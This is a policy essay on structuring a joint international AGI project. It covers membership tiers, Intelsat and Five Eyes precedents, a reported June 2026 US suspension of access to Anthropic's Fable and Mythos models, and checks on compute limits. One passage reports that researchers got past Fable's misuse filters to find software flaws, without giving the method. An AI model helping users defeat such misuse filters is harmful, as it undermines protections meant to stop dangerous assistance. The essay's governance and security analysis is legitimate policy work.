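Gilligan argues that the trade-off depends on an assumption, often unstated, that every member must meet the same standard. Many treaties don't require this. Suppose two states want to clean up a shared lake and a third is reluctant. Letting the first two pollute more would not win over the third, which wants to pollute more itself but would still like the others to stop. The obvious treaty sets strict limits for the first two and a loose one for the third.

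Under this approach, the four states above make commitments of 9, 7, 4 and 1, or 21 in total. A single rule for all four gives 4 × 1 = 4, and the club of two gives 2 × 7 = 14. The club could eventually reach 4 × 7 = 28, but only if both reluctant states agree to commitments of 7.

Gilligan's model goes further, because in it states bargain over how much each will cut. Let xᵢ be the amount that state i pollutes and zᵢ the amount it would choose if left alone. Its loss is

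(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + the sum of xⱼ² over all the other states

A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the invited states and sets a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, another round of bargaining follows. In one numerical example, the treaty with more members also produces deeper cuts. Without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four lowers total pollution to 3.47. Including the fifth lowers it to 2.18, although that state cuts only from 2 to 1.34. Three of the cleaner states emit 0.11 each instead of 0.33, because they now get something in return. The proposer emits slightly more, 0.51 instead of 0.47.

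Gilligan points out, however, that the fifth state would be better off outside, enjoying the others' cuts while making none. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. A state with its own frontier AI programme would not have to choose between joining and having no agreement at all. The core could start without it, and it would then benefit from any restraint the core showed.

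Gilligan also accepts that the trade-off remains where one policy has to cover every member. Countries that use the euro, for example, share a money supply, and the strict entry tests may have been meant to exclude governments that would have pushed for more inflation.

### Leaks and races

The reply works for pollution because pollution adds up, so a tonne less from a reluctant state helps as much as a tonne less from a keen one. The same is roughly true of funding an AGI project, since even a small subscription buys some computers, and of research that the project intends to publish.

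Secrets don't add up in this way. Suppose that four members each hold a copy of the weights, and that three of them guard it well enough to keep the risk of theft at 1% a year. The fourth has lighter duties and a risk of 20%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks within a year is

1 − 0.99³ × 0.80 ≈ 22%

Without the fourth copy it is about 3%. The thief needs only one copy, so guarding the other three carefully makes little difference.

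Gilligan's model also fits a race poorly. In his formula, the amount a state would choose to pollute doesn't depend on what other states do. He chose it partly for simplicity and mentions that with other formulas, states might pollute more when others cut back. Something similar seems likely in a race to AGI. A member with a loose training limit could pull ahead while the others held back, and members with strict limits would see this and want to abandon theirs.

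The model's punishment for cheating is not much help either. If a member breaks its limit, the others return to their old pollution levels for a set number of rounds, and then cooperation resumes. This hurts the punishers too, since they also suffer from one another's pollution. The threat works if states expect many more rounds and care about them, but a state that reached AGI first might not have to play another round on equal terms. A member with a loose limit could also overtake the rest without cheating.

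Preventing leaks and preventing races also require different memberships. In the four-state example, if depth means the security of the weights, the club of two achieves a depth of 7, because the states outside have no weights to lose. If depth means a limit on training, the same club leaves the other two states with no limit. If the state that wants a depth of 1 is a rival with a frontier programme, a weak limit on all four might be worth more than a strict limit on two. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's advice to start small is therefore sound for deciding who holds the weights but risky for deciding who accepts training limits.

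Their argument requires the rival to join later, but it may have little reason to. Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, looked at four areas of EU policy and argued that how strongly reluctant states are drawn to join depends heavily on the kind of good the willing states produce. Schengen's members can reserve travel without border checks for countries that take part, so a country loses something by waiting. A core that slows its own training makes the world safer for everyone, including a rival that hasn't signed anything. The state whose restraint matters most therefore has the least reason to offer it, unless the project makes accepting the limit a condition for something it can withhold, such as access to the finished system.

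### Which duties can differ

A workable rule is to let members' duties differ in an activity if the member with the loosest terms could not undo what the others have achieved, even by doing the worst those terms allow. If it could, the solution depends on whether the project can keep a state out of the activity. The project can control who receives the model weights, so it can give them only to members that meet a common security standard. But leaving a state out does not stop it from training models on its own chips, so the training ceiling has to be the same in every tier and, if possible, outside the project as well.

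| Activity | Worst that a lightly bound member could do | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Leave the project with a slightly smaller budget | Can differ |
| Research meant for publication | Contribute little | Can differ |
| Remote use of approved models | Let its users attack other members | Price and volume can differ; rules on misuse cannot |
| Holding the weights | Lose a copy to a thief | One standard for all holders; other members get no copy |
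| Training large models | Overtake everyone else | One ceiling for all |
| Hosting data centres | Let a foreign developer train above the ceiling | One reporting rule for all |

Forethought's draft treaty comes close to this on training, since members and outsiders in good standing face the same threshold.

A single ceiling brings back the conflict between breadth and depth for that one rule, because the state least willing to stop will press for the highest limit. The founders can accept a looser ceiling than they want, or they can offer the reluctant state concessions on terms that may safely vary, such as a lower subscription or cheaper access, in return for a stricter one.

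## Separating who builds the AI from who may use it

The founders of a joint AGI project can keep the weights and still grant other states many of its benefits, one at a time. The Intelsat for AGI proposal would give outsiders in good standing remote access and a share of the profits. Similarly, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

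### Seven kinds of access

| Right | What the holder can do | What can leak | How the core can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research secrets | Build or improve its own models | Training methods, which staff remember when they leave | It can only withhold later findings |
| Model weights | Run and alter the model without asking anyone | The whole model | It cannot recall a copy |
| Local hosting | Run a guarded copy on its own territory | The whole model, if the guards or locks fail | It can stop updates or use a remote kill switch, unless the host has disabled it |
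| Remote use | Send requests and build products on the answers | Answers that help a rival train an imitation; dangerous help, if users get past the filters | It can cut the connection within hours |
| Profit share | Spend the money | Almost nothing | It can stop future payments |
| Security assurances | Spend less on defence against the members' AI | Whatever inspectors learn while checking the promise | It can break the promise, perhaps secretly |
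| A say over deployment | Delay or block a release | Test results, including the model's weaknesses | It can change the voting rules or ignore a vote |

The rights that expose the fewest secrets are generally also the easiest to withdraw, because they don't give the holder a copy of anything valuable. The core members will therefore prefer to grant remote use, the right a cautious user should trust least. Money is an exception, since a payment reveals no secrets but the receiving state keeps the money whatever happens later.

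Weights are worth less to a poor state than the table suggests. The law firm Bristows notes in its commentary *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that frontier models usually need a data centre to run. A state can vote on deployment without a data centre, but the vote works only if whoever holds the weights obeys it. Dividing the encrypted weights among several governments, as MacAskill proposes for the founders, would make the vote harder to ignore.

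### What Intelsat shared

Intelsat is the main working precedent. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a worldwide satellite communications system, partly for a quick victory in the space race and partly to win influence in developing countries. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States could have built the system alone and had no serious plan for a partnership when it committed to one.

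In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. The US government had kept developing countries and the UN out of the talks because it expected developing countries to favour one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would delay a UN negotiation. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

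Each country's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American total. An AGI project that tied votes to use would face similar arguments over what to count.

The United States started with about 61% of the votes. Later members could hold at most 17% between them, and every founder gave up votes in proportion. If newcomers held a fraction n of the votes, the American share was

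61% × (1 − n)

A starting share of 61% dilutes to 54.9% when newcomers hold 10%, and to 50.6% when they hold the full 17%. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but 61% is more likely, because 60.1% would dilute to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought also reports.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points together, so at first the United States needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. New members weakened Europe's position further, at least on paper, because they could supply the votes the United States needed. A dominant founder can therefore have its own reasons to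 admit many small members.

The allies accepted these terms partly because the interim agreements promised a renegotiation in which every member would have a say. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink by then. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also set a single rate for each type of service, including for users in non-member countries. When competition later forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, poor countries got the same cuts. Forethought thinks they would otherwise have paid much more. The rich members gradually lost interest in supporting uniform rates, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

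Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969, and many developing countries joined, but it did not win over the main rival, the Soviet Union, which launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, and the Soviet Union had little need for it because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic. This second satellite network did Intelsat's members little harm, but a second AGI programme could restart the race that the joint project was supposed to end.

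Intelsat also shared much more with its members than an AGI project probably would. Members had free access to its inventions and technical data and could own the ground stations on their territory. Sharing was easier because armed forces built their own classified satellites, and American arms-export rules kept much of that technology from Intelsat. An AGI project could not easily separate military from civilian technology, because the same weights might serve both purposes.

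### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly remote access can end. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme, could use it.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the order was the first export control on specific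 AI models.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the order was necessary. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's filters and used it to identify software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintains that this exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after Amodei refused.

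On 26 June the department allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign Glasswing partners could get access to Mythos.

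Allies had little influence over any of this. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, then lost it within days. The EU negotiated with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* claims that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's filters before the release, but that work gave it no right to keep using the model.

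The government may not have intended to hurt its allies. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, from an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials wanted to stop a model they thought unsafe and that export control was the only legal tool available immediately. That explanation fits the first two weeks, when Americans had also lost access, but it fits the next few days less well because the government restored access for American organisations before any ally.

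Europe lost fairly little in practice. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) noted a week into the ban that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and free of controls, and that models with freely downloadable weights were only months behind. But customers could switch only because several companies were competing. If a joint AGI project absorbed the leading developers, or if its treaty banned frontier training elsewhere, a state that lost access might have no comparable model to switch to.

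The order's treatment of employees should also worry the smaller founders of a joint project. If the project kept its computers on American soil, as Belfield proposes, an order with the same wording would bar British and Dutch engineers from a model they had helped build, regardless of their governments' voting shares.

### The argument over dependence

The same episode offers one of the better arguments for separating use from control. While the models were off, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and every user of Fable got it when the model returned. If 20 governments had held copies of the weights, nobody could have switched the model off everywhere or made all 20 install the filter. Fewer copies also give thieves fewer targets. Most states mainly want to use the system anyway.

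The main argument against separation is that users become dependent on the core, which can then exploit them. In the earlier inequality, a state accepts an offer when p × B − C > O. Suppose the benefits B are worth 10, the costs C are 2 and the outside option O is worth 5. The state accepts if it puts p, the chance that the core delivers, above 70%. The events of June 2026 would lower most governments' estimates of p. But suppose the state has already joined and let its own programme decay, so that O has fallen to 1. It will now stay as long as p is above 30%, so the core can treat it much worse before it leaves.

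The core could use this power without cutting anyone off, by raising the price of access or hinting that access depends on a vote in some unrelated dispute. No public evidence shows that Washington made such demands in June, but European politicians saw the danger. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug whatever infrastructure they control. The EU gets more than 80% of its technology from outside its borders. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

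Such plans would raise O and give allies some protection, but they could also defeat the purpose of the restrictions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. If allies respond by building their own frontier models, dangerous capabilities will spread beyond the few places where the restrictions were meant to keep them.

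Users also have no say over safety, even though a misused model can harm them wherever its owner is based. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked the US government to lift it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were too weak. The US government could ignore both views, and Europe could neither keep the models available to its cyber defenders nor stop their release elsewhere.

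Only one of the seven rights, a say over deployment, deals with that complaint directly. Granting it exposes much less than sharing a copy of the weights, so the core could give it to many states without much added risk of theft. The core might still refuse because it would have to give up power. A government that wants the final word on a military technology will more readily give outsiders money than votes.

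### Contracts, local hosting and escrow

A contract can compensate a user for losing access, but it can't keep the model running, because no court will make a company break an export ban. According to Bristows, AI companies' standard terms usually leave the customer with that risk. Many let the provider suspend the service when the law requires it. They often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside the parties' control that excuses the provider from delivering, while the customer still has to pay. Large customers can negotiate for notice, lower fees or the right to cancel for free.

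Refunds would also be small compared with the possible harm. A state that paid $1 billion a year for access and lost it for 18 days could reclaim about $49 million. That might be fair if officials only had to draft letters without the AI, but not if hospitals or tax offices had stopped working.

Good lawyers might not have foreseen the June order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and companies widely relied on them. The order treated remote access as something the department could control, although Mayer Brown notes that Congress was still considering a bill to grant that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but lawsuits usually take much longer than this ban lasted.

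A treaty would do better in one respect, because it would bind the government that issues such orders. The members could require a joint vote for any suspension longer than, say, three days, and make the government that imposed it pay compensation. But most governments would want an exception for national security, which was the reason Washington gave in June. Unless the treaty limited that exception, it would fail in the cases that matter most.

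Local hosting means running the model in a data centre on the user's territory. AI Frontiers recommends that Europe build computing capacity for American companies, because a company that needs European data centres has a reason to resist restrictions on Europe. This is plausible because computing capacity is scarce. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for it. But this leverage works slowly, and a government worried about security may not care much about a company's costs.

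Hosting Fable in another country would not have kept it running in June, because the order required a licence for transfers within a country as well as across borders, and it applied to Anthropic wherever its customers were. An American company running Fable in Frankfurt would have had to shut out German users too. A host could ignore such an order only if it could run the model without the company's help. It would then almost hold the weights, and the core would have another copy to protect from theft. The project could use locked hardware that runs the model without revealing the weights, but the host would physically possess the machines and have years to attack the locks.

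Under escrow, a neutral party would keep an encrypted copy of the weights and release it if the core broke its promise. Software buyers already use escrow to protect themselves in case a supplier goes bankrupt. The members of an AGI project could divide the key among five trustees in different countries, so that any three could unlock the copy. They would have to define a breach carefully. Suspending access for 18 days to repair a filter should not trigger the release of the weights, but using the same excuse for two years probably should.

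Release would also be permanent, even if the dispute ended a month later. The core would therefore press for conditions so strict that the trustees might never act, and users might doubt that they ever would. The copy would be useful only to a state with a suitable data centre, and it would go out of date unless the core kept depositing new versions.

The core could reduce the risk by placing each model in escrow once it had a successor, which would give users a minimum level of capability that nobody could take away. At present this would be worth little, because anyone can download models only months behind the frontier. If the project's treaty stopped other developers from advancing, freely available models would fall further behind and the deposit would become more valuable. States that had given up their own programmes would then benefit most from it, so they should ask for it before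 closing them.

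## Sharing secrets in widening circles, as intelligence alliances do

Besides the finished model, the members of a joint AGI project would have training methods, findings about what the model can do, and warnings of planned attacks to share. Intelligence agencies have shared secrets among allies on unequal terms since the Second World War. The best-known intelligence alliance is the Five Eyes, whose members would be five of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan.

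### How two parties became five

The Five Eyes began as an agreement between two countries. On 5 March 1946, British and American boards for signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) signed what later became the UKUSA agreement. They promised not to tell any third party about it, and GCHQ, Britain's signals agency, did not acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday. GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), later released papers from 1940 to 1956, which NSA announced in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). A lawsuit by the campaign group Privacy International then brought out appendices from as late as 1961, but the group had still not seen the current agreement when it wrote *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

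The NSA's declassified *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) file includes a revision that representatives of the American and British agencies informally agreed to in October 1956. Under it, each side gives the other everything it intercepts, decodes and translates, unless both agree to an exception. But either side may withhold a technique when its "special interests" require it, as long as it notifies the other and describes the technique well enough to convey its significance.

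Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not signatories. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, calls their treatment anomalous because they lacked the signatories' privileges but did not count as third parties either. The 1956 revision kept them in this middle position. It let the American board deal directly with Canada after hearing Britain's views, but with Australia and New Zealand only through Britain or with British approval. Those two countries shared a signals centre in Melbourne with Britain, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* calls all three countries "Second Parties".

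Second parties share signals intelligence by default and need a reason to withhold it. The default is reversed for third parties. The 1956 text requires Britain and the United States each to get the other's agreement before dealing with a third party, and to pass on whatever it receives from the deal. A third party such as Germany may still receive a lot of intelligence, but has to bargain for it.

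### Nine Eyes and Fourteen Eyes

The declassified UKUSA papers stop in 1961, too early to document the groups known as the Nine Eyes and the Fourteen Eyes. Public knowledge of these groups comes mainly from NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked in 2013. Based on these documents, newspapers reported that the Nine Eyes adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway to the Five Eyes, and that the Fourteen Eyes also includes Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The larger group's name in the leaked papers is SIGINT Seniors Europe. Internal newsletters from the same leak date it to 1982, when it had nine members.

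This is weak evidence that there are two further ranks with their own rules. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* calls both groups alliances but cites no document. The groups may be little more than regular meetings of agency heads with some shared channels. Official texts establish only the ranks of second and third party.

### How the circles work

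A clearance is a government's decision that a person may see secrets up to a given level. Allies will rely on one another's clearances only if their security rules are similar. Britain required Canada, Australia and New Zealand to give "unequivocal acceptance" to its handling regulations before it would work with them, and to follow those regulations if they wanted to keep collaborating. Companies need clearance too. Under a 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States, which Privacy International obtained, a firm that a third country owns, controls or influences cannot receive secret contracts unless the government releasing the information makes an exception. A similar rule might bar an AI company from secret contracts if it sold shares to the whole world, as Bostrom proposes.

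Originator control means the source of a document decides who else may see it. Between governments, this becomes the third-party rule. In the 1961 agreement, the recipient promises not to pass information to a third government without the supplier's consent, and to use it only for the purpose given. Officials apply the rule by marking each report with the countries that may receive it. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* compares the system to pipes and valves, because agencies rarely close a whole channel and usually tighten the markings or exclude a topic instead.

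The rule is only a promise. In 2017 President Trump told Russian officials in the Oval Office about highly sensitive counterterrorism intelligence from a Middle Eastern partner. The partner could complain or share less in future, but could not take the information back.

Officials can also edit a document to hide its source before sharing it with outer circles. In an early example, the 1956 revision allowed forces to send some intelligence uncoded in urgent cases, if possible as orders worded so that nobody could trace them to intercepted messages. A captain could then follow an order to change course without knowing about the intercept behind it.

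### Warnings, test results, methods and weights

These controls suit some of an AGI project's secrets much better than others.

| Secret | Clearances | Originator control and the third-party rule | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Few people need to know the source | Work well, since the recipient mainly has to act | Nearly as useful as the original |
| Evaluation results | Testers and inspectors need them | Can keep results from inspectors | Useful, but readers must trust the editor |
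| Algorithmic secrets | Every engineer who uses a method learns it | Hard to enforce once engineers know the method | Either unhelpful or too revealing |
| Model weights | Few people need a copy | One breach is permanent | Part of a model does not work |

Warnings are the easiest secrets to share. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, gives two examples from CIA statements in 2025. The agency said it had helped Germany foil a Russian plot to kill the head of an arms manufacturer, and had given Austria intelligence that let it disrupt a planned attack. Neither country is in the Five Eyes. A joint AGI project could similarly tell every state to repair a software flaw without revealing how its model found it.

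Evaluation results also remain useful after sensitive details are removed. A health ministry can prepare for a model that helps novices make a pathogen without seeing the testers' questions or the model's answers. But if the core reports that its new model is safe, or not yet dangerous enough to worry about, a rival government will want the raw results, because the core has a strong incentive to remove the embarrassing parts.

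The third-party rule could make this worse. The 1961 text forbids disclosure only to a third government, but Privacy International notes that governments have also used such rules to keep shared intelligence from oversight bodies. In an AGI project, British inspectors might need Dutch consent to read a Dutch test report already in a British agency's files. The founders could avoid this by agreeing from the start that the project's inspectors may read every test result.

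Algorithmic secrets are techniques that let a developer train a better model with the same amount of computation. An analyst can use a report without learning how a spy obtained it, but an engineer can't use a training method without knowing it. The number of people who know the secret therefore grows with the number who work on the model. Suppose that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

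200 people: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

2,000 people: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Limits on use are also hard to enforce. A member that receives a method only for safety research might use it in its own training, and inspectors would struggle to prove where its engineers got the idea. UKUSA also bars the parties from giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other party consents. An AGI project would need a similar rule, since some members would have AI companies that want these methods. Editing material before sharing it helps little, because many useful methods fit in a sentence or two. UKUSA requires a party that withholds a technique to describe it, and for an AI method even that description could give the method away.

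The analogy with intelligence sharing fails almost completely for model weights. A model normally uses all its layers in sequence to produce an answer, so half the layers would produce nonsense. The core could give outer members a smaller or weaker model, but that would be a separate product. The fact that partial weights are useless helps only with storage, as in MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders.

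Intelligence sharing, unlike weight sharing, can also survive an occasional betrayal. Just Security cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who describes cooperation between intelligence services as a form of barter. A service that leaks a partner's report may get fewer reports later, which gives it a reason to be careful. That threat matters much less to a government that has copied the weights and can run the model itself.

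### When trust falls

In 1985 New Zealand's government refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. In response, the United States ended most military cooperation and cut much of the intelligence it supplied, and in 1986 it suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand. But New Zealand stayed in the signals partnership throughout. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, intelligence cooperation fully resumed in August 2009, although New Zealand still banned nuclear ships.

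The released UKUSA papers make cooperation conditional on handling secrets properly, but New Zealand lost its access over an unrelated offence. It had no published condition to meet to regain that access, and waited 24 years for American policy to change.

Canada has faced threats over equally unrelated matters. Lagassé (2025), in *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*, discusses a report that the US commerce secretary had warned Canada's finance minister, during a tariff dispute, that Trump was considering removing Canada from the Five Eyes. Canada is still a member. In November 2026, Newsday's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026) described new Pentagon limits on dealings with Canada. A Pentagon spokesman said they would not affect defence intelligence sharing, and a Republican senator thought they mainly discouraged informal contact. But an official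 from a Five Eyes country said the United States had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms", without formal notice.

The other members have also lost access to particular subjects. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, barred them all from American intelligence on the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, according to Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025). Operational military intelligence was exempt. Since the current UKUSA agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it allowed this. Britain and Australia lost access to a whole subject on one official's order, even though they belonged to the inner circle.

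South Korea's case in 2026 fits the third-party rule better. In March its unification minister told parliament that North Korea was suspected of enriching uranium at Kusong. Al Arabiya's *US limits intel sharing on North Korea over Seoul comments* (2026) reports that Washington protested that the remarks had revealed American intelligence without permission, and partly restricted the satellite intelligence it gave Seoul. The Korea Times' *US restricts intelligence-sharing with S. Korea on N. Korea's nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that the South Korean military said its readiness had not suffered, but that worries remained about gaps in its surveillance.

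Allies have also reduced what they send to Washington. In late 2025 Britain and Canada reportedly stopped supplying intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because they believed American strikes on the boats broke international law. Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) lists this among several signs that allies want more independence. The head of a Dutch intelligence service said in October 2025 that it now decided "case-by-case" what to share with the United States, according to Grey Dynamics. Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reports that Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has been looking for new partners to reduce the service's dependence on American data.

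Much of this comes from anonymous officials, and no country has left the Five Eyes. When trust falls, the partners apparently share less and say little about it. A member may not know that it has lost access, because a month without reports could mean that nothing happened. In an AGI project, an associate that stopped receiving safety findings would likewise not know whether the core was withholding them or had none to share. The founders could borrow UKUSA's rule on methods and require the core to tell members whenever it withholds a finding they would normally receive, and roughly what it concerns.

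Britain and Canada could also retaliate by withholding intelligence that the United States wants. Few outer members of an AGI project could make a comparable threat, except those that supply chips or chipmaking machines.

### Has a third party ever moved inward?

There is no public record of any third party becoming a second party. Canada, Australia and New Zealand gained status over time, but they started out in the Commonwealth exception. Even that exception was not open to every Commonwealth country on equal terms. India and Pakistan were also members in the 1950s, but the UKUSA appendix named only Canada, Australia and New Zealand as collaborating countries, and Britain had to hear the American board's views before it began work with any other. *The Five Eyes Book* (Vucetic, 2024) introduces a study by Vucetic and Hager Ben Jaffel that traces the partnership's politics partly to imperial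 ties, which no applicant can acquire by meeting conditions.

Other states have shown interest in closer ties. After the Snowden leaks, Germany sought a mutual no-spying agreement with the United States but did not get one. In 2021 a US House subcommittee asked for a report on the benefits and risks of bringing Japan, South Korea, India and Germany into the Five Eyes. None has publicly joined. One may have been promoted in secret, since the original agreement stayed secret for decades, but a secret promotion would not encourage other states to earn one.

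Trust has some advantages over published criteria. A state could pass every formal security test and still have ministers who leak secrets, and core members who rely on judgment can keep it out. They can also cooperate closely with outsiders without promising them anything. Germany and Austria accepted American warnings because they were useful, whether or not either country hoped for a higher rank.

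That kind of exchange requires little of the outsider. A state would be unwise to close its AI programme in the hope of eventually gaining the core's trust. The founders could publish criteria for the tiers that receive warnings, test results and remote access, and let the core decide who holds the weights. They should then tell applicants that they may never receive a copy of the weights, even if they meet the criteria.

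## Writing safety and compute conditions that can be checked

An entry condition works only if applicants can show that they meet it. For an AGI project, the conditions that matter most are the hardest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them. States can already verify agreements to pool money or computers for a common goal. They cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, such as a limit on training, but about five years of serious effort would probably make that possible. A joint project founded tomorrow could therefore check that an applicant had paid its subscription, but would have much more trouble checking that it was keeping to a training limit.

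### Five conditions

Belfield wants governments to make AI companies give notice of large training runs, report large data centres, describe their security and share the results of safety tests. The founders could ask much the same of applicant states. A fifth condition, from Forethought's draft treaty, is that the state has not attacked members.

| Condition | Evidence | Who collects it | What it reveals | Confidence in late 2026 |
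|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unapproved training above the threshold | Activity logs, repeats of sampled work, power readings, staff reports | The project's inspectors | What the state uses its chips for, perhaps its code and data | Low; could become high |
| Declared chips and data centres | Sales records, serial numbers, site visits, satellite images | Chipmakers, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Where the computers are, including military ones | Fairly high for large sites, low for small ones |
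| Security standards | Audits and staged break-ins | Security agencies or hired testers | Weak points that a thief would like to know | Medium; other attackers may succeed where the testers failed |
| Safety testing | Results of agreed tests on the model in use | National AI safety institutes | The model's dangerous abilities | Medium that the tests took place, low that a pass means safety |
| No theft or attack | Traces in the victim's computers, intelligence | The victim and its allies | How the victim detects intruders | Low |

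Security standards can vary with what a state receives. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which the third level would probably stop criminal gangs and the top levels are meant to stop other states. An associate that only sends requests to a model might have to meet the third level, while any state that holds the model's weights should have to meet the fifth.

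A state can pass the agreed safety tests and still have a dangerous model, because it might submit a weaker model than the one it uses or the tests might miss the danger. AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, according to the *Summary* (2026) of verification methods by MIRI, a research institute that thinks powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. The founders should therefore require tests but not treat a pass as proof of safety.

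The condition that a state has attacked nobody makes a poor entry test, because no state can prove it. Harack and colleagues point out that governments can build and store cyberweapons in secret, and that victims often cannot tell who attacked them. Most of the evidence would come from the core members' own intelligence agencies, which would not want to show it to the accused. The founders could instead treat an attack as a reason to withdraw benefits, after a panel that includes outsiders has seen the evidence.

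### How long it takes to reach 10²⁷ FLOP

Forethought's draft sets the training limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. Assume that one H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which allows for the time it spends waiting for data. With 100,000 of them, a developer would reach the limit in

10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

A million chips would need about 29 days, and 10,000 would need almost eight years.

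Those figures are fairly reassuring about a single hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can find most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. A cheat with one smaller site would need more than eight years, and its chips would be obsolete by then.

Compliance is harder to check if a cheat has many sites. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. These probably belong to many owners. But if one government had them all and divided them among 200 sites, each site would have only 5,000 chips, and the sites together could reach the limit in a month.

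A lower compute limit would catch more of the dangerous models but would be much harder to enforce. The limit in MAGIC is 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in 29 days. A site with 1,000 chips draws about a megawatt and uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Somewhere between 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres are at least that large.

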